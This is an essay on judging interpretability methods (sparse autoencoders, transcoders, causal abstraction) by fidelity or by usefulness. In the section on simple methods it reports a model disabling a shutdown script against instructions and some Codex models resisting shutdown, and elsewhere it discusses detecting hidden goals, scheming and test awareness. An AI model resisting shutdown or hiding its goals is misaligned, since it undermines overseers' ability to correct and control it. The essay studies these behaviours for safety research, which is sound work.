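# Judging interpretability methods by the analyses they make possible or by their fidelity to the network

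## What the methods extract and the two standards for judging them

Interpretability research tries to explain how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers design the training process but not the computation it produces, so the finished network is a very large collection of numbers without documentation. Researchers extract simplified descriptions from it, such as lists of the concepts that the network seems to represent or diagrams of how some of those concepts lead to others. They have several methods for doing this but don't agree on how to tell a good description from a bad one. Some judge a description by its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches the network. Others judge it by its usefulness, meaning what it lets people find out that they previously could not, or could only with more effort.

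### Activations, neurons and features

Most of the networks in question are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token position. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write one layer as two additions:

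x_mid = x + attention(x, earlier positions)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Both parts only add their output to the running list, so the list at any depth is the starting list plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this list the residual stream.

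Inside an MLP, each number in an activation belongs to one neuron. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity, so activations are hard to interpret one number at a time. One proposed explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. A single number h carries two concepts, each either present (1) or absent (0), and h is the first minus the second. A value of 1 then means the first concept is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both concepts occur together, because they cancel and h is 0 again. If each concept occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000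 inputs. Storing concepts this way causes few errors as long as they are rare, but it produces a neuron that responds to two unrelated things.

A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, though. Shi and colleagues give the example of two concepts at right angles, one per neuron. If that arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both concepts, but the concepts are still at right angles and no information is lost. Researchers still dispute how closely trained language models fit the superposition hypothesis, and Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether it is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful". In that respect, superposition is a simplifying assumption, a premise that researchers know or suspect to be partly false but adopt because it makes an analysis feasible.

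The word "feature" has no settled definition. Here it means a unit that an extraction method finds and that researchers take to stand for one concept. The unit is usually a direction in activation space, which is a fixed pattern of numbers. The feature is more strongly active when the activation contains more of that pattern.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts overlap, a method that returns at most one direction per neuron cannot find them all. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual response. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, that rebuilds an activation from a few active features out of a large dictionary. An encoder first turns the activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder turns the strengths back into an approximate activation x̂:

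z = ReLU(Ux + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves most strengths at zero. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths. Training sets the matrices U and D and the constants b and c so as to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without some pressure towards sparsity, a dictionary wider than the activation could copy its input.

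An SAE whose dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from the first two directions at strengths 3 and 4, a total of 7, or from the last one alone at strength 5. The penalty favours the single feature because its total strength is lower. The penalty also favours some error. If (0.6, 0.8) is removed from the dictionary and λ is 2, the exact rebuild has a loss of 14, while (3, 3) has a loss of 13, with 1 from the error and 12 from the strengths. Shi and colleagues call this tendency to understate strengths "shrinkage". Some later designs counter it by using separate calculations for whether a feature is active and how strong it is. Others drop the penalty and cap the number of active features.

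A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input. It can therefore replace the layer, which an SAE cannot do because it is trained to reconstruct its own input.

A replacement model is a network in which researchers have swapped some parts for a more interpretable approximation. *Circuit Tracing*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, uses one built from cross-layer transcoders, a variant of transcoders whose features contribute to several layers at once.

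A researcher who already has a concept in mind can skip the dictionary and train a linear probe instead. The probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples, such as sentences marked as French or not French. If it succeeds, the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but the network may not use that information.

Researchers test whether it does by intervening, which means deliberately changing an activation or a feature and observing the effect. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, researchers take activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is", insert them while the model processes the same prompt about France, and check whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. Steering is intervening to change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations or subtracting it.

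### Three kinds of fidelity

Researchers use the word "faithful" for several different properties. Dunefsky and colleagues apply it to the squared-error term in the transcoder's loss. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) studies circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers consider responsible for particular tasks, and calls a circuit faithful if it preserves the network's performance on its task. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, reserves the word for descriptions that use the same mechanism as the network. These properties need separate names because a description can do well on one and badly on another.

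Reconstruction fidelity is how closely a description rebuilds the network's activations. Suppose an SAE rebuilds the activation (3, 4) as (3, 3). The squared error is 1 and the squared length of the original is 9 + 16 = 25, so the SAE has recovered 96%. The usual published score, explained variance, is stricter. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) gives the formula, which averages over many activations and divides the squared error by the squared distance from the mean activation, rather than from zero as above. If the mean were (3, 2), the denominator for (3, 4) would be 2² = 4 instead of 25, and the same reconstruction would score 75% on this activation.

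The chess study also reports a ratio of plain lengths, which in the example is 1 to 5, or 20% error. All its replacement layers had a length ratio below 0.3 and an explained variance above 0.6. These two numbers give rather different impressions of the same layers, so such a percentage means little without its denominator.

A deeper limitation of squared error is that it weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, even though the network may hardly use that variation. Shi and colleagues describe a case where 593 features of an ordinary SAE clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing the values along that direction with values from other inputs, at every token after the first, barely changed the model's output. An SAE trained to preserve the model's outputs as well as its later activations used two features for the same direction.

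Behavioural fidelity is how closely the network's outputs stay the same when the description replaces part of the network. Dunefsky and colleagues measure it by running the original model on a large body of text and recording its average loss, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token. They then replace the MLP with the transcoder, run the same text again and take the difference between the two losses.

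A common way to report the result is "loss recovered", which compares the increase in loss from the substitution with the increase from removing the activation. Say the loss is 2.0 normally, 10.0 with the activation zeroed and 2.4 with the reconstruction inserted. Zeroing raises the loss by 8.0 and the reconstruction avoids 7.6 of that increase, so the loss recovered is 7.6/8.0, or 95%.

This score, too, depends on the baseline in the denominator. Some researchers replace the layer's output with its average activation instead of zeros, which usually raises the loss less. If the loss rose only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would score (4.0 − 2.4)/(4.0 − 2.0), or 80%. Shi and colleagues find both conventions in published work and warn against comparing scores across them. A high percentage can also hide a large loss of ability. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, with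 a 16-million-feature SAE inserted, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Neither measure establishes that the description computes its result the way the network does, which mechanistic faithfulness requires. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Many procedures can put a list in order, and the sorted list does not reveal which one was used. He traces the problem to the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE models what an activation contains, and Olah argues that any set of features that accounts for the activation in understandable terms is a legitimate description of it. A transcoder models a computation, so it can produce the right output while misrepresenting how the network produces it.

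For example, suppose a layer receives two numbers, a and b, that are equal on every text in the data set, and outputs a. A transcoder that outputs b makes no errors on those texts, so its reconstruction fidelity and behavioural fidelity are both perfect. If we then set a to zero and leave b unchanged, the layer's output drops to zero but the transcoder's output stays the same. Interventions like this test mechanistic faithfulness, because a description that is right about the mechanism responds as the network does to changes that were not in the training data.

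As a possible remedy, Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the layer's Jacobian, the table of how much each output changes for a small change in each input. In his toy model, adding a penalty to the training loss for the difference between the two Jacobians removed a feature that the transcoder had memorised from repeated data and that the original layer did not have. In the example above, the Jacobian is (1, 0) for the layer and (0, 1) for the transcoder, so the cosine similarity between the two is 0, where a perfect match would give 1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses this similarity to assess six transcoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. In the late layers, the transcoders score 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a sparse selection of the layer's own neurons. The Jacobian describes only the response to small changes. Olah also does not want a perfect match, because he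 expects superposition to add clutter to the Jacobian that a good description should leave out.

Shi and colleagues' six-level scale of claims about features distinguishes preserving a model's behaviour from having the same mechanism. Preserving the behaviour after a substitution is level four. Level six requires the account to predict the results of interventions it was not fitted to. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that practice is often less strict. It objects that the field treats two mechanisms as equally faithful whenever their outputs agree in tests, even if the readable parts of a transcoder correspond to nothing in the original model.

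### Usefulness

Usefulness is how much a method improves the answers that people or programs give to a stated question, compared with simpler methods. Nobody can judge it from the description alone, because it depends on the question, who is asking and what they would have done otherwise.

The usefulness of an SAE depends on the available alternatives, even though its fidelity to the network does not. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's model represents the sex of loan applicants, and SAE features let her classify 90% of test cases correctly. That is much better than guessing, which would get 50%, but slightly worse than a linear probe that gets 92%. A colleague who has no labelled examples and does not know which attribute to worry about cannot train the probe, so a dictionary of features that he can browse may be his best option.

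Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, defend a more demanding version of this standard. They call interpretability work actionable if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability research. They grade such work by how precisely it specifies the action and by how much evidence there is that the action helps. A statement that the work "could inform safety research" gets the lowest grade for precision. Their checklist also includes beating standard baselines, such as prompting the model differently or fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples).

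By this criterion, a discovery about a network is not yet actionable if it changes no decision elsewhere, though Orgad and colleagues grant that exploratory work has value. Under the broader definition, the discovery would be useful if it answered a stated scientific question better than simpler methods could. Both definitions require comparison with a baseline. Sharkey and colleagues argue persuasively that, without fair comparisons, demonstrations of usefulness can push the field towards methods that work only in best-case scenarios and on simple tasks.

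### How the two standards come apart

An exact copy of a network is perfectly faithful in all three senses but explains nothing, because it is as hard to understand as the original. SAEs can approach the same result. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can reduce reconstruction error by making dictionaries much larger and sparser, and that at the limit every data point has its own feature. Such a dictionary would be no easier to understand than the data.

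A description can also be easy to read and false. To test readability, Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features and looked at the texts that activated each one most strongly, without knowing which method it came from. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features to be interpretable. This test measures whether a person can see a pattern in the texts, and the pattern may come from the texts more than from the network. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which human annotators did much the same for directions in the activations of BERT, an older language model. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which data set the texts came from.

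## The arguments for and against judging methods by their use

### The microscope argument

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave one of the plainest defences of judging a method by its use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they used a replacement model to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku reached particular answers. They knew that the replacement only approximated the original, and they left the systematic evaluation of the method to a companion paper. But they regarded case studies like theirs as the best test of a method's value, just as scientists judge a microscope by the discoveries they make with it.

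The argument's premises are that a microscope should be judged by the discoveries it makes possible and that a tool for extracting features is the same kind of instrument. Lindsey and colleagues add that the field is still looking for the right abstractions. If so, a score based on today's abstractions could reward the wrong thing. Anthropic had already published a short essay in March 2024 on why qualitative work might matter more in interpretability than in other fields. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), also from Anthropic, similarly defends a newer tool as imperfect but good enough to uncover a lot of important structure.

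Lindsey and colleagues mainly want to use their method to come up with hypotheses. Once a researcher has a specific hypothesis about a network, a simpler tool such as a linear probe may be able to test it. They expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be harder than testing it, and the researcher has to test the wrong guesses too. If each test takes a day and the thirtieth guess is right, the search takes thirty days. They report that when their method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one or two hours, although follow-up tests take longer and someone has to train the replacement model first.

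Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the tool on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their case studies come from those successes. They say the tool revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but acknowledge that this judgement is subjective, since they did not register their guesses in advance or run a blinded comparison.

The analogy also leaves out how people came to trust optical instruments. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), which tells some of this history for a different purpose, describes how Galileo demonstrated his telescope to the Venetian Senate by pointing it at ships fifty miles away, hours before anyone could have seen them with the naked eye. Senators who doubted the telescope could check it by waiting for the ships to come closer. So when Galileo observed the moons of Jupiter, which nobody could check that way, he already had evidence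 that the instrument showed what was there.

Microscopes needed a different check, because nobody can inspect a cell by walking closer to it. The philosopher Ian Hacking describes one in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Technicians draw a labelled grid at ordinary size, shrink it photographically and view it under a microscope, which shows the grid they drew. Without such checks, an instrument can lead to false discoveries. In the 1820s several anatomists reported that animal tissues consisted of tiny globules, but Thomas Hodgkin and Joseph Jackson Lister looked with better lenses in 1827 and did not find them. If microscopes were judged only by the discoveries made with them, the globules would have counted in favour of the older ones.

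Lindsey and colleagues check their diagrams by intervening on the original model, which is a partly independent test. Their diagram for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas passed through features for Texas. When they suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the model answered Sacramento rather than Austin. They warn that their way of intervening guarantees some agreement between diagram and model, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. Their practice is therefore stricter than the microscope analogy suggests. They use case studies to judge whether the method is worth having, but they don't take a case study as proof that its own account is true.

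### Google DeepMind's case for proxy tasks

Calls to evaluate explanations by their use predate sparse autoencoders. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim (2017) distinguished tests with real users on real tasks, tests with people on simplified tasks, and tests without people that use a formal score as a proxy for interpretability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, urged researchers to connect their methods to concrete use cases. Stephen Casper argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools, and Orgad and colleagues take up this point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends testing whether people with an explanation predict a model's behaviour better than people without one, and whether people can use an explanation to find the cause of an error or propose a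 fix.

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind extended the demand to research that aims at understanding for its own sake. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team explains why it gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

- The team wants artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people) to go well, and wants its research to pay off within about ten years.
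- Researchers fool themselves easily, and they make faster progress when they get regular feedback from objective tests.
- Near-complete reverse-engineering is still far out of reach. The error left by SAEs shows no sign of going away, and networks often compensate when researchers disable a component, which muddies the results of interventions.
- Researchers have already obtained useful results from very incomplete understanding.
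- Therefore researchers should judge interpretability work, including ambitious reverse-engineering, by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error".

Although the team is concerned with AGI, it would recommend roughly the same approach for many other long-term goals. It thinks even someone who only wants scientific understanding should validate insights with objective tasks.

The team objects that nobody knows how much a given amount of approximation error matters. Perfect reconstruction would obviously be valuable, but the team considers it unrealistic and could not say what a smaller but non-zero error would allow anyone to do. If one SAE recovers 95% of the loss and its successor recovers 97%, that is an improvement, but an auditor still wouldn't know whether she can now find a hidden goal that she would have missed before. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and believes it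 learned far more from trying them on tasks than from improving these scores.

The team defines a proxy task as an objective task on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal nobody can measure directly, which it calls the North Star. A proxy task is good if success on it would persuade a researcher that the goal was closer. One of the team's examples is motivated by wanting to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. The North Star is to identify hidden goals in powerful future systems. The proxy task is to train a current model to have a known hidden goal and see whether investigators who haven't been told the goal can discover it.

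In exploratory work, a researcher may follow her curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, but then has to look for a task that would validate what she found. The team also wants the validation to use terms from outside interpretability. For example, it would be weak evidence to report that a feature has causal effects and appears, from the texts that activate it, to represent a model's awareness of being tested. Better evidence would be that steering with a direction derived from prompts about testing changes how often the model resorts to blackmail.

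yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post from May 2026, objects that this approach combines two scoreboards, one for understanding and one for improving a metric, and that the metric will win. A researcher who works with a network's internals pays the extra cost of doing so but still has to beat people who only adjust prompts. The projects that survive will be the ones that beat them, whether or not anyone learned how the network works.

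The Google DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. When a project's product is an explanation, the task may be to make a falsifiable prediction and check it. In the team's example, if a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, removing that direction should make the model comply. The team also considers it less important for explanations of this kind to beat rival methods.

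This answer narrows the disagreement considerably. The team rejects reconstruction error and loss recovered as measures of progress, but it can't be rejecting fidelity altogether, because predicting the effect of an intervention that the description was not fitted to is also the test for mechanistic faithfulness. yogesh's worry is then about incentives, and it could still come true if reviewers and managers pay more attention to an improved metric than to a correct prediction. The post gives examples of methods that might do badly by both standards, but no evidence about which projects researchers have dropped.

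### Trying simple methods first

The Google DeepMind team combines proxy tasks with a rule it calls method minimalism. Researchers should start with the simplest methods that might work, such as changing the prompt, steering, training a probe or reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and build something more complicated only if those fail. The rule is meant to counteract the team's admitted bias towards intellectually satisfying techniques.

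Its example is an investigation of why Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, interfered with its own shutdown. While solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal, the model learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled a shutdown script in the terminal, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought, which suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing the problems or complying with the shutdown came first. After they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and they never needed to examine its activations.

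One success on one model doesn't show that the explanation carries over to others. The team reports that, in follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The rule also works better when researchers know what to look for, as they did here because the shutdown problem was visible in the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues want their tools for cases where nobody has thought of the right hypothesis yet. The Google DeepMind team mostly agrees with them on this. It lists discovering the unexpected among the strengths of interpretability and still considers SAEs powerful for it, but objects to using them when a researcher already knows what to study and can build a data set for it.

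### When a proxy stops tracking its goal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. The Google DeepMind team applies this to its own proposal with the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could catch 90% of the lies in a benchmark but only 5% of the lies that matter, which are told by a more careful future model that rarely makes such admissions. Further work to raise the benchmark score might only make the detector better at recognising admissions.

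The team recommends that researchers regularly look for flaws in their own proxy tasks. They should ask how success on the task could diverge from success at the goal, test on different data, and change the task if it no longer tracks the goal. Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, supports the shift to proxy tasks but considers this advice inadequate because it doesn't tell researchers how to recognise that a task has stopped tracking the goal. They could spend months on the wrong problem while their scores improve.

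Checking a proxy against its goal is hard in general because it requires another measure of the goal, and here the goal concerns models that don't exist yet. Researchers can sometimes imitate an expected difference between current and future models. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post discusses prefilling, a technique that forces a model to begin its answer with words such as "My secret plan is" in the hope that it will complete the confession. The commenter expects prefilling to work less well on models that are clever enough to look out for it, and proposes giving a current model knowledge of the technique and testing it again. This would expose one way the proxy can fail, but researchers can only design such tests for failures they have thought of.

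Amer's objection doesn't by itself favour fidelity scores, because they are proxies too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a larger dictionary may improve reconstruction while splitting one human concept across several features, and that a stronger sparsity penalty can make features look cleaner while losing information about causes. A researcher who optimises either reconstruction or sparsity can therefore end up with a worse explanation. Fidelity does have one advantage, because the network already exists and anyone who suspects that a description doesn't match it can intervene on both and compare the results. Nobody can yet test today's lie detectors on the lies of future systems.

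### The case for full understanding

The Google DeepMind team gave up the goal of completely understanding how neural networks work. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends that goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) and gives two reasons for it.

Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, so a model that behaves well because it shares its developers' aims may be hard to distinguish from one that is only pretending to. Gao compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by having it print occasional messages. Each message gives the programmer a little information and may mislead her. A proper debugger lets her see what the program is doing and may reveal several wrong assumptions at once.

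The other reason is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones. Researchers who know why a safety technique works are more likely to know whether it will work on the next system, or at least to get a warning before it fails. Gao compares using techniques that nobody understands to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the fault disappears.

The Google DeepMind team thinks that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will probably look fairly similar to current language models. If they don't, the team says, it is hard to know in advance which discoveries will carry over, and much existing interpretability work wouldn't. So Gao's second reason depends partly on a forecast about AI and partly on whether deep explanations transfer better than shallow ones, which neither side tests directly.

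Gao agrees that a field needs feedback but thinks measures of understanding can provide it. In one test, a researcher writes an explanation of when a feature activates, predicts its activations from the explanation alone and inserts the predictions into the model. If the explanation is good, the model should perform as well as before. Another test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that are equivalent according to the explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well. Gao reports that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strongest metrics he and his colleagues can think of, so they use weaker ones and try to make them stricter over time.

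As evidence of progress, Gao compares two circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. The one published in 2022 contained over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and left the MLPs unexplained. His team's recent circuits need about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer test of faithfulness is also somewhat stricter. Both tests replace activations outside the circuit with averages, but the newer one averages over general training text rather than examples of the task. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gao's team trained new models with few connections so that their circuits would be simple, while the earlier researchers worked on a model they had not designed. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models.

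One commenter replies that the goal is unattainable because no person can hold in mind all the detail about the world that a large model contains. Even if Gao only requires that a person could answer any particular question about the model given enough time, that person would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that made the answer wrong, which again requires knowing the whole network. If Gao settles for answers that are merely more reliable than those of simpler methods, the commenter doesn't see how his programme differs from the pragmatic one.

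Gao and the Google DeepMind team would still disagree about how to measure progress in the years before the programme pays off. Gao could report that his circuits had passed a stricter faithfulness test, and the team would ask what anyone could do with the circuits. Each would learn something from the other's measure, and the team describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says that it should continue.

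Jacob Steinhardt (2025) tries to combine the two programmes in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*. He thinks the pragmatic approach pays too little attention to how networks build complicated computations from simpler ones, and that the ambitious approach is indirect and perhaps impossible. He proposes using a large amount of data to train an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of a network's internals, such as predicting the result of an intervention. The designers also force the assistant to pass its findings through a form that people can read. In his team's Predictive Concept Decoders, for instance, one part of the assistant compresses activations into a short list of concepts and another answers questions from that list alone.

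Steinhardt values sparse features because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. On that view, a sparse description could be worth having even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be wrong.

The weak point of Steinhardt's proposal is the choice of task, because it needs one that an assistant can't do well without learning something important about the network. An assistant that predicts a model's answers from its activations might recover the prompt from them and guess what any language model would reply. It could score well while learning very little about this model's mechanism. Predicting the effects of unfamiliar interventions would be harder without understanding the mechanism, so the proposal is more convincing with that task.

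### Curiosity without a task

Bau defended curiosity in response to the Google DeepMind post, with the example of the telescope. Venetian craftsmen already made spectacles, which met an obvious need, and merchants and senators soon wanted telescopes for spotting ships. Galileo had no practical reason to point one at the sky, but he did, and found evidence that the Earth is one planet among several. Bau concludes that researchers should ask what it means to think even if the answer has no application.

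A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long cared about the great questions of his time. Bau agreed and added a passage on the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. The corrected story no longer counts against judging instruments by their use in the broad sense, because Galileo's telescope helped to answer a stated question better than the naked eye could. The story still counts against judging them only by practical benefits, or only by benefits that someone foresaw.

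A commenter on the Google DeepMind post makes a similar point, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The team concedes that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs and that its time limits may cause it to miss some of them. It argues only that too many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical. This is a claim about how researchers currently spend their time, which the team admits it finds hard to judge.

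Some evidence comes from within the field. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts lists improvements in AI that came from interpretability. For example, the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for a different family of language models. Induction heads are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Anthropic researchers first described them in a two-layer transformer. The Google DeepMind team now holds projects on such small models to a higher standard, because the models' quirks may not generalise. The finding about induction heads did generalise, but a list of successes can't show how many similar projects produced nothing useful.

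### False assumptions and the purposes that justify them

Philosophers of science have had a related argument about simplifying assumptions, which they call idealisations. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation allows for their size and attraction. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 25 °C, the ideal law gives a pressure about 0.4% higher than the van der Waals equation in a 25-litre container and about 11% higher in a one-litre container. Whether the false assumptions are acceptable depends on the size of the container and how accurate the answer has to be.

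Angela Potochnik argues in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that science aims at understanding rather than truth as such. Idealisations help people see causal patterns that a complete description would hide, and which pattern matters depends on what the researchers want to know. On her account, an idealisation can be a permanent part of good science rather than a stopgap.

Will Fleisher's *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022) applies this idea to methods that explain a complicated model with a simpler one. Critics had objected that the simpler model works in a completely different way, so it gives a rationalisation and not an explanation. Fleisher answers that idealised scientific models also misrepresent what they describe, yet give people genuine understanding. Transcoders and replacement models face the same objection, and their defenders could give the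 same answer.

Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, accepts that falsehood alone doesn't discredit an explanation, but she doesn't think calling it an idealisation is enough to defend it. Researchers have to examine whether its distortions can form part of a successful idealisation for its purpose or whether they deceive. She concludes that leading methods of two common kinds fall short, those that score the importance of each input and those that tell a person what would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might explain a refused loan by the applicant's income and debts and leave out dozens of factors that barely affected the result. That would be a reasonable simplification. But if the applicant's sex had tipped the decision, leaving it out would deceive her about why she was refused.

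The comparison with physics is generous to interpretability, because chemists know which assumptions of the gas law are false and can measure the pressure to find out how much that matters. Interpretability researchers often don't know which of their assumptions fail or how badly. *From Approximation to Emergence* accordingly treats faithfulness as non-negotiable and lists legibility and breadth as further requirements. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) requires at least descriptive accuracy and relevance. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want to use interpretability to find faults that ordinary performance tests miss, but they argue that its claims must first be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

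Orgad and colleagues see less tension because they think a successful application is itself evidence that a finding reflects the model and not an artefact of the analysis. This is sometimes right. If a description leads an engineer to a fault, and repairing the fault fixes the problem, she has some reason to believe the description. But an intervention can also succeed for a reason unrelated to the explanation. The Google DeepMind team raises this possibility about Anthropic's attempt to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, since the steering direction might have contained concepts that directly caused bad behaviour. The team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

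Fidelity matters most when a user can't check the result by other means. An auditor who finds signs of a hidden goal can look for further evidence of it. If she finds no signs of one, she has to rely on the method's ability to detect what is there. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their present methods found no problems in a model, that would justify only a very modest change of mind about whether the model is dangerous.

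Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden goal, and her method detects such goals a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a search that finds nothing, the probability is still

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 7.7%.

If the method detected 95% of hidden goals, the same result would bring the probability down to about 0.6%. The auditor can't learn the detection rate from her discoveries, because they don't include the goals she missed. She has to test the method on models with known hidden goals.

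## What formal results say fidelity can settle

An auditor who can't check a description by other means would like a perfect fidelity score to guarantee that the description is right. It does so only if no wrong description can also get a perfect score. Several groups have studied mathematically when this holds, and their results are mostly negative unless they add assumptions about how networks store information.

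The dictionary from the earlier example shows the problem, since it can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly from (1, 0) and (0, 1) together, from (0.6, 0.8) alone, or from a mixture of all three. If (0.6, 0.8) has strength t, giving the other two strengths 3 − 0.6t and 4 − 0.8t makes the error zero for every t from 0 to 5.

Reconstruction error therefore can't show whether the network stored one concept or two. The sparsity penalty is lowest at t = 5, because the total strength is 7 − 0.4t. But this solution is wrong if the activation came from two concepts that happened to occur together. The answer depends on the assumption that few concepts are present at a time, and the fit to the activation provides no evidence for that assumption.

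### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Interventions can provide evidence beyond what reconstruction provides. Causal abstraction is a formal standard based on interventions. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that corresponding interventions have the same effect on both.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study a small network that receives four objects and answers yes if both the first pair and the second pair match, or if neither does. One candidate algorithm works out whether the first pair matches, does the same for the second pair, and compares the results. An interchange intervention tests whether the network stores the first of these intermediate results:

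1. Run the network on a base input such as (A, A, B, C). Only the first pair matches, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input such as (D, E, F, F), where the first pair doesn't match, and save the part of the activation that supposedly stores this fact.
3. Run the base input again, but insert the saved part and let the network finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now treats both pairs as not matching, so it answers yes.
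5. Check whether the network also answers yes.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm agree.

For the second step, the researcher must know which part of the activation to save, but the network may spread one variable over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers in which each variable has its own positions. They swap the numbers in those positions, apply the map in reverse, and run the rest of the network on the result. Distributed alignment search, a common method for finding such a map, trains it so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. The map is usually a rotation, on the assumption that the network stores each variable along fixed directions.

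### What happens when the map can be arbitrarily complex

The definition of causal abstraction does not require a rotation. Sutter and colleagues prove that without some such restriction the standard becomes trivial, given five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
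- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm that solves the task has an alignment map with which the network and the algorithm agree on every interchange intervention. The theorem covers swaps of values that arise from real inputs or from earlier such swaps. It is narrower than the abstract's claim that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, because it does not cover networks that fail the task.

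In outline, the proof is that a sufficiently complex map can compute from an activation whatever the algorithm would have computed, because each activation identifies its input. After a swap, the map must return an activation to the network. By the third condition, some activation leads to the algorithm's answer, so the map can return that one. Because the map itself has carried out the algorithm, the test provides no evidence of how the network computes its answer. Sutter and colleagues compare this to an extreme form of overfitting.

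The theorem shows that such a map exists but not that training can find it, so the paper also reports experiments. With rotations, accuracy on the pairs task fell substantially in the network's third layer, which seems to show where the network stores the intermediate results. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, and this apparent finding disappeared. But even with the flexible map, accuracy stayed near 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and does the rest in one step, probably because the map was still too small.

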